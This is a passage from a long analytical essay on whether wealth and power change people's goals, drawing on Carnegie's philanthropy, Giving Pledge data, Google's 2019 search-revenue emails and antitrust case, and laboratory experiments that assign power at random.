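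In the memo, Carnegie worried about what business would do to him, but *Wealth* does not address that. He published the essay nineteen years after the date he had promised to retire, when he had a great fortune to defend. American Heritage suggests that he wrote it partly to quiet his conscience, and cites another of his essays, where he remarked that the rich may find "refuge from self-questioning" in the thought of what they spend on others. William Jewett Tucker, a theologian who reviewed the argument in 1891, objected that it assumed the point most in dispute, that wealth inevitably belongs to the few. If that is assumed, the question of who should have had the wealth in the first place never comes up, and charity takes the place of justice.

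In Carnegie's favour, the new view in *Wealth* required him to give away nearly all his fortune before he died, whereas Museveni's argument about the plantation never requires Museveni to leave office. Carnegie struggled to give the money away fast enough because his investments earned more than $15 million a year, almost as much as the $16 to $18 million or so he was giving. By 1910 he had given away $180 million and had almost as much left. He told his friend Elihu Root that he would apparently have to die rich, and therefore disgraced. Root suggested that he hand the money to a trust and let other people worry about it. In November 1911 Carnegie put $125 million into the Carnegie Corporation of New York, quietly dropping the idea that the man who made a fortune is the best person to spend it.

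The share he gave away depends on how large the fortune was. If libraries took one seventh of it, as American Heritage estimates, the fortune was about $420 million, and the Herald's total for his gifts is nearly 80 per cent of that. If the fortune was twice the $180 million he had given by 1910, the share is over 90 per cent. By his own standard, he plainly failed to stop adding to his fortune between 1870 and 1889. But he was wrong when he predicted in the memo that he would be past recovery.

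### The Giving Pledge

The investor Warren Buffett founded the Giving Pledge in 2010 with Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates. Signers promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. Nobody enforces the promise, and the pledge's administrators do not track who has given what. The fullest attempt to track the giving is *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Institute for Policy Studies.

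Their measure divides everything a person has given by the sum of those gifts and what the person still owns. Laura and John Arnold have given $4.76 billion and have $2.93 billion left, so they score 62 per cent. Of the 32 original American signers who are still billionaires, only the Arnolds have passed 50 per cent. The 32 together have given 17.8 per cent. Another 11 original signers are alive but no longer billionaires, and Collins and colleagues think that seven of them fell below a billion dollars largely because of their gifts. The figures for current billionaires therefore leave out some of the most generous signers.

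Signers who have died are a better test than living ones, who can still say they will give the money later. Of 22 American signers who had died by July 2025, eight had given at least half of their fortunes. The average given was 43 per cent, though some estates were still unsettled. These figures are a little unreliable. Collins and colleagues count eight signers who kept the promise and 13 who did not, which makes 21 people, not 22. They also value all 22 fortunes at $43.4 billion in one place and just 14 of them at $59 billion in another.

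A low score for a living signer is less informative than it appears, because the score can still rise. Carnegie would have scored about 5 per cent on the day he sold his company and about 50 per cent nine years later.

### Fortunes that outgrow the gifts

Even after their gifts, the combined wealth of the 32 billionaires rose by 283 per cent between 2010 and 2025, or 166 per cent when adjusted for inflation. Collins and colleagues put the unadjusted rise at almost 19 per cent a year, but they divided the total by fifteen. The compound rate is about 9.4 per cent a year.

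Growth like this makes it difficult to give away half of a fortune. Suppose a $100 million fortune earns 9 per cent a year, and each year its owner gives away a fixed percentage of the opening balance.

| Given each year | Fortune after 15 years | Total given | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $276 million | $50 million | 15% |
| 4% | $208 million | $86 million | 29% |
| 7.5% | $125 million | $125 million | 50% |
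| 9% | $100 million | $135 million | 57% |

In the long run, the share of a fortune given away approaches the giving rate divided by the rate of return. An owner who gives 4 per cent a year and earns 9 per cent will approach 44 per cent and never reach half while alive, although the gifts grow every year. Buffett wrote in 2010 that he would distribute about 4 per cent of his remaining shares annually.

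A signer can therefore fall behind without doing anything to get richer. A person who only keeps shares that other people are bidding up is a weak example of proxy pursuit. Collins and colleagues agree that many signers have fallen short because their assets are growing too fast. But keeping the shares is still a choice, and a signer who wanted to give away half their fortune could give 10 per cent a year.

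The figures for growth and for the share given imply that the 32 families were worth about $237 billion in 2010, when they made the pledge, and have given away about $197 billion. Some of those gifts came before 2010, but the total is far more than half of what they had then. As a fortune grows, a promise to give away half of it requires a larger gift but also leaves the giver with more. The 32 families now have an average of $28 billion each, so if they gave away half tomorrow, they would have an average of $14 billion left.

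A separate complaint is that most of the money goes to private foundations, which donors or their relatives usually control and which must by law pay out only 5 per cent of their assets a year. Collins and colleagues estimate that these foundations received $164 billion of the $206 billion given by all the original signers. The foundations of the living original signers paid out more than the law requires, a median of 9.2 per cent in 2023. Still, a donor who gives to his own foundation can no longer spend the money on himself but keeps much of the power to decide how it is used, so if he had come to want influence, he has given up little of it.

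The Institute for Policy Studies is not a neutral party in the debate over the Giving Pledge. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) calls it a progressive think tank. In its review, the institute describes the Pledge as "unfulfilled, unfulfillable" and calls for tighter tax rules on foundations. The lead author, Chuck Collins, is an heir to the Oscar Mayer meat fortune who gave his inheritance away, according to Fortune (2025), but he does not want the Pledge to close. The team published its data, and an earlier count by The Chronicle of Philanthropy also found that signers were accumulating wealth faster than they gave it away. The findings about the growth of signers' wealth therefore look sound, though readers need not share the review's judgement of what they mean.

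### Feeney, Buffett and a man who never signed

Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, gave away more than $8 billion in his lifetime and went from being a billionaire to living modestly. Collins and colleagues found no other dead signer who had given everything away. Feeney believed in "giving while living", and Gates recalls him advising that the Pledge should ask people to give as much as possible in their lifetimes, not just half. He helped inspire the Pledge's founders, so the Pledge cannot be what made him generous. George Soros, the investor, has never signed it. Fortune (2026) reports that, by Forbes's estimate, he has given away 76 per cent of his wealth, compared with 30 per cent for Buffett. A public promise seems neither necessary nor sufficient for giving on this scale.

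Buffett is the nearest modern parallel to Carnegie, though he never set a limit on what he would earn. In his pledge letter, *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) promised to give away more than 99 per cent of his wealth. He wrote that spending more than 1 per cent of it on his family would make them no happier, and that owning half a dozen homes would be a burden. By his account, saturation, the point at which more of something adds nothing to what a person values, came at 1 per cent of his wealth.

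Warren Buffett's fortune kept growing after he began giving it away. In 2006 he set aside shares worth $36 billion, which Collins and colleagues put at 83 per cent of his wealth, implying a fortune of about $43 billion. When he died in December 2026, at 96, he was worth about $158 billion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *لماذا تخلى مليارديرات «تعهُّد العطاء» عن خطة لوارن بافيت للتبرع بمعظم ثرواتهم؟* (2026). By then he had given $66 billion according to Business Today's *Warren Buffett's $66 billion giving legacy* (2026), or $76 billion according to The Standard's *How Warren Buffett made philanthropy the billionaire endgame* (2026). Both totals exceed his entire fortune in 2006.

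None of this breaks Buffett's promise, which allowed for gifts after death. His revisions have mostly made it stricter. The 2010 letter gave his executors ten years after his estate was settled to spend the money, and in July 2026 he told them to distribute the shares by the end of 2034. Lake (2026), in *Before he died at 96, Warren Buffett was giving away billions faster*, reports that he had felt a need to "step up the pace". He also stopped giving to the Gates Foundation that July, after revelations about Gates's ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and favoured four foundations linked to his family. Nobody can now find out whether the rest of the world gained from his waiting, because that depends on what $43 billion could have done in 2006. Buffett saw the extra money as a means to larger gifts, and the record is consistent with that.

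### Signers who changed their minds

Enthusiasm for the Pledge has faded. According to a CNN count reported by Asharq Al-Awsat, 96 people signed in the first two years and four in the first eleven months of 2026. Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist, says that he has privately urged about a dozen signers to withdraw and that most of those he spoke to at least regretted signing. *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him calling it an "Epstein-adjacent, fake Boomer club". He argues more seriously that the money may go to left-wing charities chosen by Gates. Ron Conway, an investor close to Gates, denies that the Pledge has liberal leanings, according to *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows* (Shibu, 2026). Buffett called the Pledge "quite a success" in March 2026, and a spokesperson told CNN that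 it had changed norms of generosity.

Two signers have moved away from their pledges. Brian Armstrong's letter disappeared from the Pledge's website in 2024 without explanation, and in 2026 Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast that much philanthropy has a negative effect on the world. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle and one of the earliest signers, wrote in 2025 that he was "amending" his pledge to fund his own research institute, which includes for-profit ventures that the Pledge does not cover.

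Armstrong and Ellison may each be right about charity. In *Good Riddance to the 'Giving Pledge'* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen welcomes the Pledge's decline and suggests that some billionaires may be reinvesting in their companies instead. A founder who believes that his company does more good than any charity has a reason to keep his shares, much as Carnegie had a reason to keep his mills. But Carnegie's new reason also required him to give the fortune away in the end. Armstrong's reason, on its own, doesn't require him to give anything up, while Ellison's still involves spending the money on an institution that carries his name.

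A newer promise will provide a cleaner test. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, promised as a student in 2010 to give away a tenth of his income throughout his working life. Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) reports that he and Anthropic's six other founders also promised 80 per cent of their shares before the company was listed on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values that pledge at $112 billion and notes that the founders can take it back. Because they made it before the listing, they could not have known the share price. It is too early to judge whether they will keep it.

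### How a stated limit can move

Carnegie's limit of 1868 was a fixed sum, so anyone who read the memo could tell when he had passed it. Buffett and the Pledge instead use a share of the fortune, which grows as the fortune grows. One per cent of what Buffett owned in 2006 was about $430 million, and one per cent of what he left in 2026 was about $1.6 billion. Buffett never claimed to need the larger sum, and said his life already gave him everything he could want. But someone who did want to spend more could do so without ever breaking this kind of limit, as long as he kept getting richer.

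A limit stated in words can also shift, because a man's idea of comfort can easily rise with his income. In 1889 Carnegie asked rich men to live modestly, but he put no figure on a "competence", meaning enough money to live on comfortably, and he later owned a castle in Scotland.

The people a man measures himself against may also change. American Heritage describes Carnegie in 1868 comparing the businessmen around him, who could do nothing but make money, with his childhood heroes. These were his father and uncles, who were radicals and talked about literature, history and politics. By their standards, $50,000 a year was plenty. Forty years later, the New York newspapers were publishing a running tally that compared his gifts with John D. Rockefeller's.

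## Google's founders on advertising, and Google Search as a monopoly

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, published a paper about their new search engine, Google. In an appendix they warned that a search engine funded by advertising would tend to serve advertisers at the expense of the people searching. Google became by far the largest search engine funded that way, and in August 2024 a federal judge ruled that it had broken the law to keep its monopoly. Unlike Museveni and Carnegie, Google is an organisation, and most of the people running it by then had played no part in the warning. But the court case made public emails in which employees argued about a proxy while their colleagues pressed them to increase it, a kind of evidence that biographies rarely contain.

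### The warning of 1998

Brin and Page (1998), in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described a prototype of Google that held 24 million web pages and took one to ten seconds to answer most queries. Their appendix on advertising starts with a search for "cellular phone". One of the top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, because PageRank, their method of ranking pages by the links pointing to them, rated it as important. A search engine that sold phone advertisements would have had trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. Brin and Page therefore expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

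Brin and Page thought the bias would be hard to detect. A search engine called OpenText had reportedly sold places at the top of its results, and the uproar helped end it. But they expected the market to tolerate an engine that quietly raised the scores of friendly companies a little. They had also noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's home page when someone searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search, which a better engine would have made unnecessary. From the consumer's point of view, they wrote, "the better the search engine is, the fewer advertisements will be needed", although some advertisers would always pay to promote a new product or win customers from a rival.

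The appendix is weak evidence that Brin and Page had earlier endorsed a standard for their own conduct. They were predicting how other people's companies would behave, and they concluded that it was crucial to have a competitive search engine that was transparent and belonged to the academic world. They did not promise to run one. They founded Google the same year, and it began selling advertisements in 2000.

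The founders made a firmer commitment in their letter to investors before the 2004 share sale. They wrote that Google's search results were unbiased, that it accepted no payment for them, and that it clearly labelled its advertisements. They also compared managers distracted by short-term targets to a dieter who steps on the scale every half hour. Unlike Carnegie's memo, the letter was meant to attract investors, so it is weaker evidence of what the founders privately wanted.

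### How the revenue grew

Google handled about 80 per cent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 per cent in 2020. This was partly because its search engine was good and partly because it paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others to make it the default on their phones and browsers. These payments came to $26 billion in 2021, according to the ruling cited in Bloomberg Government's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults*.

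Search revenue is the number of queries multiplied by the average revenue from each. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's advertising business in 2019, agreed in court that the search advertising team had consistently met a target of about 20 per cent growth a year between 2010 and 2018. By 2018 the number of queries was contributing less to that growth, and in an internal presentation Google called revenue per thousand queries the "dominant growth driver". These details come from the Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement*, slides presenting one side's case, though much of it is Google's own documents and testimony.

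Advertisers bid in an auction to appear beside a search, and Google's formula decides who wins and what they pay. The advertising team could raise revenue per query by changing the weights in the formula, which changed the prices. Jerry Dischler, a vice president in charge of Google Ads, agreed that some of these changes had raised the typical advertiser's price by 5 per cent, and that revenue usually rose as a result. In notes from 2017, staff discussed whether to raise prices and recorded that 10 per cent was "believed to be safe". Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the government, described experiments in which a 10 per cent price increase raised revenue by 5 per cent, because some advertisers cut back but most paid.

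Not everyone at Google thought this could last. The Justice Department's list of exhibits, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, includes a Google document from November 2018 whose title calls relying on the ads quality team for 20 per cent growth "a Fragile Strategy". If higher prices were not enough to meet the target, the company also needed more queries, which were the search team's responsibility.

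### The code yellow of February 2019

On 1 February 2019 finance staff asked the search team to raise its target for daily desktop users in the United States and Germany. Shashi Thakur, a senior member of the team, refused, writing that he had no way to fine-tune the number of users and that "there was a good reason our founders separated search from ads". His complaint is in *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, 2019), an email chain named after its subject line. Ben Gomes was then the head of search.

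Another executive in the chain, Nick Fox, explained why the advertising side was annoyed. If Google were a factory making widgets, he wrote, the advertising team would be responsible for the price of each widget and the search team for the quantity. The advertising team was doing everything it could to raise the price and thought the search team was not trying hard enough to raise the quantity. Fox agreed, but he also thought the search team's approach had served Google well, while the advertising team's approach had produced strong revenue growth but also two and a half screens of advertisements on some mobile searches.

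Four days later Dischler and a colleague declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency for which Google moves staff from other work. In *search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), Dischler blamed the weak revenue on queries growing much more slowly than forecast, particularly on desktop computers; on launches meant to raise revenue being slightly behind the previous year's schedule; and on lower spending by some kinds of advertiser, such as American financial services and car companies. The emergency would end once revenue had met the forecast for at least a week and the launches were on course. Dischler asked the recipients not to share the message, partly because Google prided itself on "not asking our teams to worry about revenue".

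The search team was negotiating its own target, which was to increase commercial queries by 2 per cent in 2019. These are searches that suggest someone wants to buy something. Thakur pointed out that his team was also trying to make searching more efficient, which could reduce queries. On 4 February a colleague had the 2 per cent figure removed from the company's published goals because she feared a leak would create expectations among investors. Dischler was unhappy about the change. Fox asked why they had moved away from the goal, and suggested not counting efficiency gains against it. Thakur asked what that could mean, since "it is the same product and the same user". Fox still wanted a number the advertising side would find credible.

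Gomes replied to the chain on 6 February and agreed with Thakur that "we are getting too close to the money". He thought it was good to want more queries and users, and reasonable for his team to help find out why queries had fallen, but not reasonable for them to help with lost revenue. He worried that "growth is all we are thinking about" and that privacy and innovation were being neglected. But he said he could be persuaded either way.

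### Why more queries can mean a worse search engine

Thakur had compared a search engine to a shopping mall. A mall's owners want people to come back often and want each visit to be efficient, but an efficient visitor looks at fewer products. Over several years a good mall attracts more visits and sells more, but in any one quarter, improving the visit can reduce the number of products people look at.

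The number of queries a search engine receives is the number of tasks people bring to it times the number of queries each task takes. A better engine immediately reduces the queries per task, but the number of tasks grows only slowly, as people learn to trust the engine. In the invented figures below, a group of users starts with 1,000 tasks a week and needs two queries for each.

| Search engine | Queries per task | Tasks per week | Queries per week |
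|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Better, at first | 1.6 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Better, after users bring 30% more tasks | 1.6 | 1,300 | 2,080 |
| Worse, at first | 2.4 | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| Worse, after users take 10% of tasks elsewhere | 2.4 | 900 | 2,160 |

A manager who has to meet a quarterly target would choose the worse engine, because it still gets more queries than the unchanged one even after users have taken a tenth of their tasks elsewhere. Its query count would fall below the unchanged engine's only if users took away more than a sixth of their tasks. How soon that happens depends on how easily people can switch. It may take a very long time when a company has 90 per cent of the market and is the default on most phones.

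*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), by Ron Kohavi and colleagues, describes a bug that gave some users of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent, because people had to search again and found the advertisements more useful than the results. Kohavi and colleagues concluded that a search engine should aim for more visits per user and fewer queries per task. Brin and Page would have predicted the rise in advertising income from their airline example.

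Unlike the test scores in the standard example of Goodhart's law, query counts were never a good measure of quality over a few months. They may well be a decent one over many years, because people come back to a search engine that works. Gomes and Thakur both understood this, and they objected because the company wanted to judge them over the shorter period.

### Gomes's testimony, and a closer call in May

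The code yellow lasted seven weeks. Afterwards Raghavan thanked Gomes for his engineers' "heroic" work and warned that queries were still too low to meet the year's plan. Gomes drafted a reply and showed it to other executives. He wrote that most of the new staff in search had gone to growth projects and that he feared Google was neglecting research. He added that "we could increase queries quite easily in the short term in user negative ways", such as by turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements.

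The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads*, a reprinted Bloomberg report, describes Gomes's testimony about this draft at the 2023 trial, where he was Google's own witness. He testified that he had been listing "things we would never do", that he wrote the draft to vent his annoyance, and that he never sent it to Raghavan. He also said he had never liked queries as a metric, because a product improvement should help people find answers quickly. A Google spokesman, Peter Schottenfels, said that neither the company's advertising systems nor the advertisements shown for a query affect the ordinary results.

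Gomes's explanation is believable. Someone planning to degrade the product would be unlikely to reveal the plan in a sarcastic complaint. Gomes and Raghavan also met soon afterwards and agreed to replace the query count with a metric based on groups of queries, as people do when they notice that a proxy has gone wrong and still care about what it stood for. But his examples show that the search team knew how to hit the target by making search worse.

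That spring, the advertising team wanted to reverse a change to the address bar in Chrome, Google's web browser. The change, made about seven months earlier, had reduced the number of Google searches. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, wrote on 30 April that everyone agreed the reversal would be "worse for users and product usability". He offered other ways to increase queries, including suggestions he thought people would find helpful and experiments with moving search suggestions towards the top of the list. Fox agreed that users were better off with the changed address bar, but he doubted that it mattered much to them and noted that a lot of money was involved.

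In *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019), Dischler answered on 3 May that without more queries, the sales staff would miss their quota for the second quarter in a row, Google would again disappoint the stock market, and a further fall in the share price would hurt colleagues who lived in expensive places. He asked "how badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" and whether they should reconsider the reversal. He also said that he was proud of Google's "pure approach" and did not want to poison any team's culture. The exchange ends with his question. Dischler was knowingly proposing to make the product slightly worse to meet a revenue target, and colleagues who could have refused outright were bargaining with him. But the proposal was a small change to an address bar, a much smaller step than turning off spelling correction.

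### What the court found in 2024

Judge Amit Mehta ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google held monopolies in general search and in text advertisements, which look like search results. He also ruled that Google had unlawfully protected these monopolies through exclusive agreements with phone makers and browser companies. He did not accept that Google had monopoly power over search advertising as a whole, which also includes advertisements with pictures and prices.

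Mehta found that Google had charged advertisers "supracompetitive prices" for text advertisements, meaning prices higher than competition would have allowed, according to passages reproduced in the Justice Department's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. He also found that the product had become worse for advertisers, who received less information about the searches that triggered their advertisements and could no longer opt out of having them matched to searches beyond the exact words they had chosen. AdExchanger's *noteworthy nuggets from the 286 page search antitrust ruling against google* quotes his view that the only apparent constraints on Google's prices were "potential advertiser outcry and bad publicity".

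Brin and Page had predicted a bias towards advertisers, but a company with no serious rival can take advantage of both advertisers and users. The ruling shows the harm to advertisers most clearly. The government's slides also include an internal Google comparison with Japan, where Yahoo Japan competed for the same budgets. Google's staff wrote that advertisers there split their spending and that this reduced the pressure in Google's auction. One country is weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that a rival had been holding prices down there.

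The findings about ordinary users are more ambiguous. In 2020 Google studied what would happen if it deliberately made its search results worse, and concluded that a significant drop in quality would not reduce its search revenue. Mehta treated this as evidence of monopoly power, because he reasoned that only a monopolist can stop worrying about losing customers. But he did not find that Google had gone on to make its results worse.

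If Google's managers had cared only about revenue, the study would have given them a reason to stop paying for better results. But Mehta also found that Google had hired thousands of skilled engineers, innovated consistently and built the best search engine in the industry. Some of that spending may have been meant to protect Google against a future rival or against regulators. Some of it probably happened because people like Gomes and Thakur wanted search to be good and had the budget to improve it. In the terms of the worked example in the first section, Google kept producing quality after its revenue had stopped depending on it.

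### The remedy and the appeals

In September 2025 Mehta refused the Justice Department's request to make Google sell Chrome and possibly its Android operating system. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors and supply them with search results. Google must also disclose important changes to its advertising auctions, which makes it harder to raise prices without anyone noticing. He let Google keep paying to be the default search engine because he thought ending the payments would harm the companies that receive them.

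The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that by late May Google had not handed over any data, because the committee overseeing the process had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the test for who counts as a competitor. In its appeal brief, filed on 22 May, Google argues that it won through better products and harder work, that Apple was free to promote other search engines, and that no evidence shows customers would have chosen a rival without the agreements. Google also wants AI companies such as OpenAI excluded from receiving the data.

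The government has appealed too. *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban* (Perlman, 2026) reports that in July the Justice Department and the states asked the appeals court to consider banning payments for default status. According to *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* (Koenig, 2026), both sides asked in early October for a hearing as soon as 9 December. In its last brief, filed on 19 October, Google again said that it had earned its position (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). Three days later the states argued that without a ban Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). A reversal would undo the finding of illegality, but it would not change what Google's staff wrote to each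 other in 2019.

### Hicks and the quiet life

Economists have long had a reason to expect a monopolist to relax rather than call a code yellow. In a 1935 survey of monopoly theory in *Econometrica*, John Hicks suggested that people who hold a monopoly will often not bother to make the largest profit they could. "The best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life", he wrote. Getting from a good profit to the largest possible one takes effort, and the last part of that effort earns very little.

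Suppose a monopolist with no costs can sell 20 − p units at a price of p. Its profit is p(20 − p), which peaks at 100 when the price is 10. At a price of 8 the profit is still 96, so charging a fifth less than the best price loses only 4 per cent of the profit. A firm with close rivals earns little to begin with, so it has less room for carelessness. On this view, more power should weaken the pursuit of money, because the owner would rather have leisure than the extra profit.

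Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested a related idea in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003). From the mid-1980s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, protecting managers from investors who might buy the company and dismiss them. Each law covered companies incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore separate the law's effect from local economic conditions by comparing factories in the same place, only some of which belonged to protected companies.

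Protected managers paid higher wages, especially to white-collar workers. They closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. Managers who wanted to run a bigger company would have built more factories, so the results suggest that these managers mostly wanted to avoid trouble. The study is stronger evidence than a famous case because the laws changed many managers' security at once, and few of those managers had helped pass them.

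The laws shielded managers from shareholders, but Hicks was writing about firms shielded from rivals. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2010), Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller found that the takeover laws damaged performance in industries with little competition and had no significant effect where competition was strong. Competition seems to keep managers working even when shareholders cannot make them.

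Parts of Google's record fit this well. The government's slides quote Dischler writing in 2016 that "we never really had market pressure to clean up advertising". In February 2019 Thakur guessed that for the finance staff "the free ride is ending". The search team had the comfortable position Hicks would expect, because growth in advertising had protected it from revenue targets for years. Its engineers used that freedom to make search better, which was the purpose Brin and Page had described in 1998.

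But the managers in the code yellow emails were under great strain, even though Google's market share was as large as ever. The pressure came mainly from forecasts, sales quotas and the share price. After years of 20 per cent growth, investors pay a share price that assumes more of it, so they will be disappointed if the company stays very profitable but grows more slowly. Many employees hold shares too. A monopoly protects a company from rivals, but it doesn't lower the expectations created by past growth. Google also still had some competition. Darin Fisher, who worked on Chrome, suspected that Microsoft's Edge browser was taking some of the missing queries.

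### Whose aims changed

In 2019 Page was chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Brin was its president, while Sundar Pichai ran Google itself. Neither founder wrote any of these emails, which mention them only as the people who had once separated search from advertising. Together they still held just over half of Alphabet's votes, so no outside shareholder could have forced a revenue target on them. They could have insisted on the separation, or on the contempt for short-term targets they expressed in their 2004 letter. But letting a large organisation run as such organisations usually do is much less deliberate than deciding to squeeze advertisers.

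Dischler had a revenue plan to meet, the sales staff had quotas, and Fox was trying to keep the peace between two departments. Each of them may have wanted the same things in 2019 as when they joined, and none of them needs to have come to love money for its own sake, as Mill described. Meanwhile the company as a whole moved towards what its founders had warned about, at least in how it treated advertisers. A person can also have conflicting wishes, but in a company different people have them, and the outcome depends on who has the authority to decide.

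Gomes left his post as head of search about a year after the code yellow, and that authority later passed to Raghavan, who had run advertising and now took charge of both. The emails do not show that Gomes lost the job because of his objection. But a company can change its aims by changing its staff, and the selection effect then operates inside the company each time someone decides whom to promote. Carnegie's case is different, because the man who wrote the memo was the same man who acted as he did between 1868 and 1901.

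## Laboratory experiments that give people power at random

None of the people described so far came to power by chance. Museveni fought a war for it, Carnegie built a company, and Google's managers won promotions. Their later conduct may reflect the kind of person who rises, which is the selection effect, as much as any change that power caused. Psychologists and economists can separate the two in a laboratory by assigning power at random.

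Suppose half of a group of people are greedy. Greedy people break 60 per cent of their promises and the others break 20 per cent, whether or not they have power. If half the group obtain power and three-quarters of those who do are greedy, powerful people will break 50 per cent of their promises and powerless people 30 per cent. Power has no effect in this example, but an observer would conclude that it corrupts. If a coin toss decides who gets power, both halves will break about 40 per cent of their promises.

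*Interpersonal Power*, a research review by Sturm and Antonakis, traces the worry about selection to Plato, who thought that people who seek power as an end are easily corrupted and should not rule. But assigning power by coin toss gives it to many people who would never have sought it, so experiments are good evidence of how power affects ordinary students and weaker evidence of how it affects politicians.

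### Kipnis's student managers

The psychologist David Kipnis published an early experiment of this kind in 1972 in *Does Power Corrupt?* *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes how 28 business students supervised workers from a distance on a simulated task. Kipnis told half of the students that they could give raises, deduct pay and transfer workers. The other half had to rely on persuasion.

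The managers with formal powers tried to influence their workers 198 times, and only 32 of those attempts (16 per cent) relied on persuasion. They also rated their workers lower than managers without powers did, and the more often a manager with powers had intervened, the less he thought of the worker. Managers without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation, while those with powers tended to attribute it to something external, such as pay. This is an understandable mistake, because a manager who has just offered a raise can't easily tell whether the worker would have tried hard anyway.

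Kipnis also asked the managers whether they would like to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke. Of the managers without powers, 79 per cent said yes, compared with 35 per cent of those with powers. If the two groups were equal in size, those figures represent 11 of 14 students and 5 of 14. With groups of that size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eighteen. The managers also had not said beforehand how a manager ought to treat people, so there is no earlier endorsement to compare with their behaviour.

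MacLellan could find no published replication of Kipnis's 1972 experiment by 2013, even after writing to specialists, so he tried a small one for his undergraduate thesis. Seven students sent emails to invented subordinates who were supposedly solving Sudoku puzzles. Some of the students could offer a two-dollar raise, threaten a two-dollar deduction or fire someone. MacLellan reports that they hardly ever used these powers and suggests that management norms have changed since 1972. But he counted only threats, and every manager who could offer a raise did so. His result therefore looks more like Kipnis's than he thought, though seven people are too few to settle the matter.

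### Leaders who first said what a leader should take

Two later experiments come much closer to meeting the checklist in the first section. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues had Swiss business students play variants of the dictator game for real money. In this game, one person decides how to divide a sum and the others have to accept the decision.

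The first experiment involved 478 students, of whom 162 became leaders by lot. Each leader made one anonymous decision affecting people in the same room. With one follower, the default payment was 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower. The leader could keep this split, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders could also take 150 more at a total cost of 180. Some had three followers, who shared any loss. Taking more always reduced the total payment, because followers lost six points for every five the leader gained. The table gives the estimated probability that a leader chose one of the selfish options.

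| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the students which payment a "responsible leader" should choose. About 81 per cent named the default, 16 per cent the more generous split and 3 per cent the selfish one. The researchers told everyone the result. The analysis covers 168 leaders, each of whom made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. The researchers randomly chose 72 of them to gain followers in the second stage and a new option in the third, while the other 96 kept the first-stage conditions throughout. A hundred points were worth $2.

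| Stage, for leaders who gained power | Followers | Default (leader / each follower) | Selfish | Very selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 / 70 | 150 / 10 | not offered |
| 2 | 3 | 100 / 70 | 150 / 50 | not offered |
| 3 | 3 | 100 / 70 | 150 / 50 | 250 / 10 |

A few leaders had said that the selfish payment was the responsible one, so choosing it did not break their own standard. Among the others, 44 of the 94 leaders whose power did not grow (47 per cent) never chose a selfish payment in the second and third stages, compared with 13 of the 67 whose power grew (19 per cent). The two groups had given much the same answers beforehand, so the difference came from the growth in power.

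But more than half of the leaders who gained no power also broke the standard they had named. If the powerful leaders would have behaved like them without the extra followers and options, about two in three of the powerful leaders who broke the standard would have broken it anyway. Even when a student had only one follower, what he said about responsible leadership poorly predicted what he did shortly afterwards. The students had described what a leader should do without promising to do it. Describing it required no sacrifice from them, and neither did what Bukele said about the presidency in 2013.

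### A change of values or a better offer

Bendahan and colleagues explain the result with a short formula. Let x be how far a leader tilts the payments in his own favour, and n the largest tilt that people accept as justified. The leader's satisfaction is

L + l·x − d(p)·max(x − n, 0)

where L is what he starts with and l is what he gains from each unit of tilt. The last term is his discomfort at going beyond what people accept, and d(p) is the discomfort per unit, which depends on his power p. Up to n, he can take more without discomfort. Beyond n, he goes on only if l is larger than d(p). Bendahan and colleagues assume that d(p) falls as power rises, because powerful people are less exposed to other people's expectations and notice less of the harm they do. A leader who used to stop at n then goes past it.

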